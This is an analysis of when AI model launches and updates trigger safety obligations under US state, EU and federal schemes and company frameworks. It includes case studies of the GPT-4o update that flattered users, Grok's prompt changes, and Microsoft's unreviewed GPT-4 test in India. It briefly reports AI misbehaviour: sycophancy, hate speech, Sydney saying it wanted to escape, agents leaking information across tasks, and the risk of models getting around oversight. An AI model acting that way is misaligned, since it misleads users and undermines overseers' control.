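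The amended text, from the New York State Senate (2026), has the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, the same definition of "deploy", the same exception for developing or evaluating the model, and the same duty to publish before or with a launch. The bill introduced in 2025 was broader. Its definition of "deploy", in the version published by the New York State Senate, began with "to use a frontier model", which could have made a developer's own use a deployment. The amended definition requires a third party.

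New York departs from California mainly in these ways:

- **Territory.** The act applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. SB 53's definition of deployment has no such limit.
- **Registration.** A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the regulator's costs.
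- **Incidents.** The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 72 hours, against 15 days in California, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
- **Internal use.** A developer that wants to send its risk summaries less often than every three months needs the regulator's agreement. In California it only has to notify the state in writing.
- **Penalties.** The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

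The registration rule applies earliest. A company with a team in New York would need to file before that team started developing a frontier model, perhaps long before any launch. The filing covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but not what the model can do, so it can't replace a safety review.

New York's rulemaking power may matter more in the long run. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations to implement the act and can consider further reporting or publication requirements. For example, it could try to define "substantially modified", which California leaves to the companies. A developer that reuses its California procedures in New York will therefore need to keep track of New York's regulations, even though the two statutes now share most of their wording.

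### The EU: the first supply to the Union market

The EU's AI Act applies to a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Supplying it through an API, a download or a finished product can count.

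Because of the word "first", this happens only once for each model. A launch in California or Japan doesn't count, and neither does a second product in Europe that uses the same model. Purely internal use generally doesn't count either, but the Act's preamble makes an exception for internal uses that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

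The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can be due before the model is finished.

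The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each covered model, explaining among other things why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The company gives the report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it places the model on the market, though the code sometimes allows a short delay. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. So a European launch without a public safety report may be lawful, and the AI Office may have the full report.

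The code also requires companies to keep the report up to date. OpenAI's examples of what could make it revise a report are further training that changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and a riskier use of the model in OpenAI's own systems. The last example differs from California's trigger, which depends on a new or modified model. Connecting an unchanged model to powerful new tools could require a revised European report.

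For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is due. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. If a deliberate change to a model requires a revised report, the code requires the company to finish the revision before making the change available.

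Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, whether a modified model counts as a new one depends on who modifies it. A model's life begins with its large initial training run and includes anything the same company does to it afterwards. A company can therefore sell several products under different names that all count as one model under the guidelines. An update usually leads to a revised report.

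Under the guidelines' rough test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the modifier would have to use more than 10²⁶, which is enough to train from scratch what California law calls a frontier model. Very few modifiers will reach that level. The test does not apply to a developer's updates of its own models, where a change far below one third can still require a revised report.

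### OpenAI's legal framework and its voluntary one

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is both the framework SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework the EU's code requires. OpenAI still calls the voluntary Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The Governance Framework covers frontier models as California defines them and models with systemic risk as the EU defines them, so its scope depends on their compute thresholds. The Preparedness Framework doesn't. It covers a deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability, however much computation the training took. The difference is clearest with three hypothetical models that OpenAI plans to release in both California and the EU:

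| Training computation | Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ operations, but might help a novice make a biological weapon | Outside the usual compute thresholds | Applies, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risk |
| 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Applies because of EU law | Depends on capability |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, with no plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold | Applies because of both laws | The general test is not met, though the example covering every frontier model might apply |

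The legal framework is stricter than the voluntary one in some respects. Under the Governance Framework, every covered model goes through a set of automated evaluations before deployment, so a large model with familiar abilities might need tests even if an earlier Safeguards Report exempted it from the voluntary framework's general test. The Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, although OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after launch.

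The Preparedness Framework applied to Astra before any launch, but the legal framework covers less at that stage. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

Keeping two documents also affects what California can enforce. OpenAI has designated the Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so it could face a penalty if it fails to run the evaluations it promises there. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is harder to enforce, because breaking it would not obviously be a failure to comply with the designated framework. A misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk could still violate SB 53.

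SB 53 requires the framework to address how the company decides whether a model has been "substantially modified" enough to need a new transparency report. OpenAI's document has no standard for this. Its criteria for revising a report apply to models "subject to the EU AI Act", and its lighter tests of updated models are optional. OpenAI could reasonably use the European criteria in California, but it hasn't committed to doing so, so anyone deciding whether an update needs a Californian report would have to choose a standard themselves.

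### The unpublished White House framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing scheme. The scheme concerns one danger, advanced cyber ability. The agencies measure this ability with classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

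A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. The timing of this period therefore depends on when partners get access, which may be well before a public launch. The order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval, so a company that doesn't take part breaks no rule by launching.

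Of the schemes discussed here, only this one has a government body test a model's abilities to decide whether the model is covered. Unlike a compute threshold, this test could catch a small model with exceptional hacking skills. But a company must first come forward, and a model that is dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

The framework is still unpublished. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

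In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), three people familiar with the policy said the framework would focus on the top models from American developers and exempt models with open weights. The executive order contains no such exemption. If the account is right, the framework would leave out the one kind of release that a developer cannot take back, though the reporters also noted that open models did not yet match the best American ones.

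The secrecy puts some companies at a disadvantage. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had previewed the framework with selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations wrote that month to ask for the framework's publication. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite reaching an agreement with it in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

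For now, an outsider can't tell whether a given model should have gone through federal testing. Even a company that wants to cooperate may not know whether its own model needs testing until it asks.

### One model, three launches

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. In March 2027 it opens an API to developers in California, in April it gives the model to business partners in Japan, and in June it launches in the EU. It planned the European launch from the start, signed the EU's code, and doesn't change the model between launches.

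| When | Event | Duty under these laws |
|---|---|---|
| During training | The company learns that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks |
| Every three months | Staff use the company's frontier models | Send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| March | Developers in California get access | Publish a transparency report, with risk summaries, by the day of launch |
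| April | Partners in Japan get access | No new report under the Californian or EU rules |
| June | Users in the EU get access | Have the required evaluation and risk assessment done, and give the AI Office a Model Report by launch |
| December | Six months after the EU launch | Update the Model Report, unless one of the code's exceptions applies |

The June launch is the last one, but it creates the earliest duty, which is to notify the European Commission. A compliance team that starts on European law when it begins preparing that launch will probably have missed the deadline.

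The April deployment requires no report only because the model is no longer new. If the Japanese partners had received it in March and the Californians in April, the literal wording of SB 53 would have required the report in March, since a third party can be anywhere. A court might decide that a Californian statute shouldn't apply to a deployment wholly in Japan, but a company that relies on this is taking a legal risk. If the Japanese partners were mainly evaluating the model, the exception would apply and the report wouldn't be due until April.

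A substantial modification for the Japanese partners would also change the result, because the developer would need a new Californian report in April, again on the literal wording. A small adjustment would not require one. The company's framework should explain how it tells the two apart.

The company's model may reach the EU market before its planned June launch there. Suppose a developer in California builds the model into an app and offers the app to Europeans in March. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company can then count as having placed the model on the Union market, unless it has clearly excluded use there. If the company wants June to be its European launch date, its March terms should rule out European distribution.

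New York's rules apply once the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. If some of the company's researchers work in Manhattan, the company must register before they develop the model. Otherwise, the rules might still start to apply in March, when Californian apps that use the model begin serving New Yorkers, depending on how regulators interpret "operating". The report the company publishes for California should satisfy New York's matching requirement, but it doesn't replace the registration.

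The federal scheme fits this sequence badly. If the Japanese companies are the first "trusted partners", the 30 days of government access could fall in March, when ordinary developers already have the model. A developer that wants to use the federal test in deciding whether to launch would need to offer the government access in February, before anyone outside the company can use the model.

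## Deciding whether an updated or smaller model counts as new

Companies often change their models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year. The model kept its name throughout. California law requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version, and OpenAI presumes in a footnote that most derived models need nothing extra. Somebody therefore has to decide whether each change is big enough to matter.

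A model's name doesn't reliably show whether the model is new, so a reviewer does better to ask what the developer changed. In August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ordinary ChatGPT conversations but kept the earlier version in Codex, its programming agent, and in ChatGPT Work. Two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were then in use at once. The system card for the new version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), distinguishes them only by month.

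### From retraining to a new prompt

A model retrained from scratch is the clearest case of a new model, because it has new weights and nobody can assume that the old test results still hold. A reviewer can confirm the retraining from the training records, which show a new run and the computing power it used. OpenAI called GPT-5.5 a new model and, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), ran the full set of pre-launch safety evaluations on it. The reviewer still has to choose an older model to compare the new one with. There was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

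Further fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's weights. This can teach the model new skills, but it can also weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, even if the developer only wanted a friendlier tone. A reviewer can easily detect that the weights have changed by comparing checksums (short codes calculated from the files), but has to run the same tests on the old and new versions to find out what the change did.

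A smaller model made by distillation is cheaper to run but not necessarily less dangerous, since small models can hold a lot of knowledge. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna all count as High for both biology and cybersecurity. The August version of Luna scored slightly higher than the larger Sol on a test of hands-on knowledge relevant to making biological weapons, if refusals count as correct answers. The gap was under three points, which could be noise. OpenAI doesn't say whether it made Luna by distillation, but the result is a reason not to judge any model's danger by its size.

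Smaller models can also be easier to trick. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 models, without the other protections that its products have, against prompts designed to extract high-risk biological help. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 97.3% of these attacks, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol 85.8% and GPT-6 Luna 73.8%. A reviewer should therefore test a small model's refusals as well as its abilities.

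Developers who compress a model, for example by quantizing it, try to preserve its abilities, so it is safest to assume the compressed model can do whatever the original could. Compression may preserve the safeguards less well. OpenAI uses classifiers that detect signs of harmful content in a model's internal activity, and it trains and tunes them separately for each model because the patterns differ. Quantizing rounds the model's weights, which changes those patterns at least slightly. A reviewer should check that any such classifier still works on the compressed model and rerun the refusal tests.

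New tools and features can change a model's risk even when its weights stay the same. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run GPT-6 Astra and have their own cloud computer and browser. OpenAI reused its findings about Astra's biological and hacking abilities, but ran new tests of how the model behaves when it works alone for a long time. In one test, a dot handled a series of related tasks with different permissions. When OpenAI raised the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs with a violation rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. The violations were moderate, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, but a test with a single task would not have revealed them. Reviewers can spot such changes by listing what the model can access, and what it can do without asking, before and after the launch.

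A model can also do more if it spends more computation on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that makes it do more computation in parallel. OpenAI generally treated the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially affect the risk. Such a change is easy to overlook because it may be a single number in a settings file. A reviewer should look for higher limits on computation or running time and test dangerous abilities at the new maximum. OpenAI tested the August version of GPT-5.6 for dangerous abilities at the maximum setting, and ran its everyday safety tests at the lowest setting, which covers most actual use.

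The system prompt is the easiest thing to change. It contains the standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's message, and an employee can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model.

### Grok's prompt changes

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, including a baseball player's salary. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change for that too.

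xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the May change had got round it. In the statement that IT-Online quoted, the company promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also said it would publish its prompts and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the chatbot had added old instructions to Grok's input. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

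By experimenting with the instructions, xAI identified three lines that had caused the trouble. These were instructions not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, they made Grok reinforce whatever leanings it found in a thread, including hate speech. None of them was an instruction to be antisemitic, and a reviewer who only read them might well have approved them. Testing them on a sample of real threads, including some hateful ones, would have been a much better check.

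Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025) that developers initially train models like Grok on unfiltered online data. He said the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. On this account, the prompt brought out something already in the model, so tests under one prompt are limited evidence of how a model will behave under another.

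xAI's new checks in May concerned employees who edit the prompt, but in July the instructions arrived through a change to other code. A company that wants to catch both needs to record the full text that reaches the model and compare it before and after every software update.

Requiring a full safety review for every prompt edit would be a mistake, though, because changing the prompt is also the quickest way to fix a misbehaving model. OpenAI used a prompt change for this in April.

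### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had reviewed the update before launch. As OpenAI describes the process, it runs automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of chat performance and personality. Its safety tests mostly concern direct harm by malicious users, but also cover answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff then talk to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people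 using the old one.

The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, though, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' unease because users had reacted well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

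The A/B test was a poor way to detect flattery because people often like it. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI used people's approval both to train the model and to decide whether it was ready.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

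OpenAI had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small. One of the lessons it drew was that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", and it promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an extra phase before some launches in which users could volunteer to test the model.

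A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would not have helped here. A model that flatters people is no more able to design a pathogen, so OpenAI could have followed its Preparedness Framework fully and still released this update. An update that doesn't count as a new model under such a policy may still need tests of its behaviour.

The cause also makes it hard to say what counts as a small change. OpenAI tests many minor adjustments separately, then combines them into one model. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes in this update, including those involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but might together have made the model sycophantic.

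### Choosing the comparison model

Small changes can also add up across updates. As an illustration, suppose a company must review a model when it is four times as capable as the comparison model, and the company releases three updates, each 1.8 times as capable as the version before.

| Update | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last reviewed model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8 | 1.8 |
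| Second | 1.8 | 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 3.2 |
| Third | 1.8 | 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 5.8 |

If the company compares each update with the previous version, no update ever needs a review, even though after ten updates the model would be about 357 times as capable as the last one reviewed. If the company compares each update with the last reviewed model, the third update needs a review and then becomes the comparison model for later updates.

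Under Anthropic's old rule, a model needed no further testing if, since the last comprehensive assessment, its effective compute had grown less than fourfold and it had received less than six months of fine-tuning. The officer in charge of the policy could still order testing. Anthropic measured fine-tuning in months because it had no metric for how much those improvements added.

That was a reasonable workaround, because capability has no natural unit. A company can use four times as much computing power, but a model that scores 50% on a test can't score 200%. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 97% of the hacking challenges in OpenAI's internal set, so that set can hardly measure further progress. The way a developer runs two models can even change which one scores higher. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol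 beat GPT-5.6 Sol when both produced similar amounts of text. But with much longer outputs, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 30.3%, while GPT-6 Sol's best score was 22.1%.

Small measurement errors can delay a review. If the company in the example measures each gain as 1.5 times instead of 1.8, it will put the third update at 3.4 times the last reviewed model and not review it. It will review the fourth, which it puts at 5.1 times, but by then the true gain is about 10.5 times. A fixed review date limits how long such an error can delay a review.

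Whether an update looks safer or less safe can also depend on which earlier version it is compared with. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 Instant with two earlier versions of GPT-5 Instant. On difficult conversations about mental health, where a higher score means fewer answers that break OpenAI's rules, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883, compared with 0.251 for the August 2025 version and 0.944 for the October version.

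In this case, comparison with the more recent version revealed the decline. A reviewer therefore needs to compare a new model with the previous version to catch sudden losses, and with the last reviewed version to catch slow ones. Keeping a copy of the reviewed model also helps. In its recent system cards, OpenAI takes its scores for older models from their latest versions, which may have changed since launch.

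### Shorter reviews and system card addenda

On 12 November 2025, OpenAI published a four-page addendum for GPT-5.1, which supplements an earlier system card. OpenAI had rerun its basic safety tests and described the protections as "largely the same" as for GPT-5. By then it had added mental health and emotional reliance to its pre-launch tests. It also reported that some results had got worse. For example, GPT-5.1 Thinking's score fell from 0.815 to 0.747 for harassment and from 0.976 to 0.936 for self-harm prompts with images.

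The addendum deals with severe risks in one paragraph. OpenAI continued to treat the model as High for biology because it had treated GPT-5 that way. For cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, it tested near-final versions and found no plausible chance that they would reach High. Carrying over a High rating is cautious because it keeps the safeguards in place, but it doesn't rule out that the new model has reached Critical, a possibility the addendum doesn't discuss. That was probably acceptable for a more conversational GPT-5, but it would be less so after a long series of updates, each relying on the one before. A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described the company's approach to GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

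The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 had a much fuller card, though the models kept their names. OpenAI still left some tests out, and gave its reasons:

| Subject | What OpenAI did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Ran all four tests; both models passed the threshold on three | – |
| Biology, Critical | Ran two of the three tests | Both results were below the threshold, so the third couldn't produce a majority |
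| Cybersecurity | Tested near-final versions | No later training designed to improve hacking ability |
| AI self-improvement | Ran no tests | Sol's abilities were similar to the July version's on several general tests |
| Safeguards | Reused those from July | The models had the same risk ratings as before |

The reason for skipping the third biology test is sound, given the majority rule. The reason for cybersecurity is weaker, because training for another purpose can also improve hacking ability. For self-improvement, OpenAI replaced the specific tests with general ones and gave a reason only for Sol, though it had also updated Luna. Still, readers can see what the company skipped and dispute it, which they can't do when an update comes out with no card.

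In one test, which simulated conversations about self-harm, the new Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it anyway, noting that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and promised to keep monitoring. These trials were better evidence than the ones for GPT-4o, because they measured bad answers and not just whether people liked the model. But the lack of an increase was only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI had itself warned in the GPT-5.1 addendum that such answers are so rare, and the trials so small, that the results have wide error bars.

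A month and a half later, OpenAI did not require GPT-6 Luna to take the biology tests for Critical because it had scored below a comparison model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all four tests for High. This saves testing, and the comparison model was a stronger one that OpenAI had already tested. But the two sets of tests measure different skills. The tests for High are mostly about fixing laboratory procedures, while those for Critical are about predicting how proteins and viruses behave. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than Astra on two of the four Critical tests, so a model that is weaker overall can still do better on a particular task.

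Addenda have become routine. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight documents as updates, and four were addenda or updates for existing models or families. One covers GPT-6.1 Terra, which has a new version number but appears as an addendum to Astra's card.

### When a variant can rely on its parent's review

The companies argue that a variant of a well-tested model usually needs no new safeguards, and OpenAI's results mostly support this. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol handled dangerous biology requests about as safely as the July version, scoring 0.954 on the most severe requests compared with 0.943. OpenAI's safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and similar work in both dots and Codex.

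But OpenAI knows this because it ran the tests, and testing old safeguards takes far less work than building new ones, especially when the tests are automated.

A developer can't rely on the parent model's safety results if the update changes something a safeguard depends on. Fine-tuning, for example, changes the weights that trained refusals depend on. The parent's results also don't help if nobody tested it for the relevant problem. Results from earlier versions of GPT-4o could not show how the April update would affect sycophancy, because no launch test measured it.

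An unchanged model may also need new safeguards if it is given new powers. OpenAI did a full review of its dots agents before launching them, even though the underlying model had been released less than a month earlier. Its testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation, and the company rewrote the rules for when a dot must ask its user. OpenAI also prepared an internal Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation.

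Finally, a review of the parent model goes out of date. The fifth update to a model may differ little from the fourth but a great deal from the version the reviewers saw. Anyone relying on an old review needs to know which version it covered and consider every change since.

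## Launches in one country, partner tests and previews

The best documented case of a limited release that bypassed a safety review is Microsoft's test of a chatbot on Bing users in India in late 2022. The chatbot ran at least partly on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI did not announce until March 2023. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review such models before release, and Microsoft reportedly went ahead without its approval.

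### What the board was supposed to review

The board had to review models that met the agreed capability thresholds before their "first release or downstream deployment", according to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). Downstream deployment presumably means putting the model into a product such as Bing. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, and the review included a search for unnoticed abilities.

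Microsoft did not say when the board reviewed GPT-4. The review could have taken place after the Indian test and before the wider launch of Bing Chat in February 2023.

In the same document, Microsoft presents Bing Chat as an example of careful release. Experts attacked it before the preview, and other testers used it as ordinary people would, to find problems that arise without malice. Microsoft left out the Indian users, although some of them had reported serious problems months before the preview.

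### The test in India

In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Its code name for the chatbot was Sydney.

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Gupta complained about the chatbot Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. Gupta had received hostile replies from it, according to Fortune (2023). Digital Trends reported the date of the complaint and said Sydney was tested in Indonesia as well as India.

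Few people noticed the complaint until February, when Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group elsewhere. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose then published a conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney and said it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to the older complaints, and Futurism noted that some users had described similar behaviour more than two months before the Western launch.

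These complaints show how the chatbot behaved but not which model produced the answers. Since Microsoft had been testing older models in India for two years, a strange reply in November 2022 could have come from one of them. The evidence that GPT-4 was involved came from people inside the companies and, eventually, from Microsoft.

The fullest account is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation, published in April 2026 and based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes its passage on India. As Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, was leaving a board meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of the model there "without completing a required safety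 review". Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said the matter was "just kind of completely ignored".

Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), an Indian summary of the investigation, adds that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft didn't disclose it to OpenAI's leadership. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the advice came from less senior staff or "leadership" means the directors. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported a broader warning. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, OpenAI told Microsoft that its early model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers if built into Bing. That warning might be the same advice or a separate warning.

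### Microsoft's changing replies

Microsoft first replied, in February 2023, that it had been testing "earlier models" in India since late 2020. This may be an accurate account of how the testing began, but it doesn't show which model the chatbot was using two years later.

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees publicly raised concerns about the company's safety culture. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called this his only specific complaint in the Times article and noted that Microsoft denied it. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw said that tests in India had not used GPT-4.

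Microsoft later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam Online places the confirmation after the New Yorker investigation, almost two years after the denial. That date is doubtful, because Microsoft seems to have admitted this to the New York Times in June 2024, soon after denying it, while describing the tests as small. Either way, an outsider who relied on Microsoft's first two answers would have concluded that no launch had gone unreviewed.

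### Was the rule unclear or ignored?

In the public wording, "first release" could mean the first time anyone outside the two companies uses a model, or the first time a company launches it as a product. Search companies constantly run small experiments on their users, and Microsoft was already testing a chatbot in India. An engineer who switched that test to a better model might have seen the switch as a routine update.

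The second half of the rule makes this reading harder to defend. If a review was due before any "downstream deployment", it was due before Microsoft put the model into Bing, even if the companies didn't consider the test a release. The users were members of the public using a real search engine, with no special agreement with Microsoft to evaluate a prototype.

People at OpenAI also seem to have understood the rule this way. An employee called the test a breach, and the New Yorker described the missing review as required. Microsoft's answer in 2024 is weaker evidence for the same reading. Its spokesperson denied that the test had used GPT-4 rather than arguing that small tests were exempt, but he was answering questions about an 18-month-old experiment and may not have known the facts or the rule.

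Most likely, the rule covered the test and Microsoft didn't follow it. But the board's full rules aren't public, and they could exempt small experiments. The Bing team may also never have learned that its new model had reached a threshold.

Better wording would have removed the excuse but might not have prevented the test. Microsoft had the model and ran the search engine, so it could start the test without OpenAI doing anything. In that situation, a joint board depends on the company with the product to ask for a review. The two companies could have made the review harder to skip by keeping the model off Bing's live servers until the board had recorded its approval.

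### Two more disputes about the same board

The Indian test became part of a larger argument about whether OpenAI's directors could trust what Altman told them. Two of the other allegations also concern the Deployment Safety Board.

The first is that Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports a similar account from Farrow, in which Toner asked for the documentation and found that the most controversial features had not been approved.

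The two versions agree but probably aren't independent, because both centre on Toner's discovery. Toner was also one of the directors who removed Altman in November 2023. Her account is still fairly strong evidence, because she says she checked the paperwork, and OpenAI could contradict her by producing the missing approvals. It supports the claim that the directors received wrong information, but it doesn't show that OpenAI released the features without approval, because GPT-4 wasn't public yet and the safety board could have approved them later.

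The second allegation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer when the model was announced, testified by video in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

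Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, which covered the trial, Molo put this as a premise to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was giving an opinion on a premise that Molo still had to prove, so his answer is not evidence that it was true.

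Murati's sworn statement is good evidence that Altman claimed an exemption and that she thinks the claim was false. Public reports of the trial don't make clear whether the safety board eventually reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. The jury's verdict for OpenAI and Altman, reported in KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), doesn't clarify this either, because the lawsuit was about whether they had abandoned the company's charitable mission.

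A claim of this kind is easy to believe because it could well be true. GPT-4 Turbo was a new version of a model the board had already reviewed, and a sensible rule might well have exempted it. That is a reason to require whoever grants an exemption to sign it and state which clause applies. Murati could then have asked for the document, and a reviewer could read it now.

### Partner tests and Claude Mythos Preview

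Anthropic used limited access very differently when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was unusually good at hacking, and Anthropic decided not to offer it to the general public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and according to Mowshowitz, the company and its partners planned to try to patch them.

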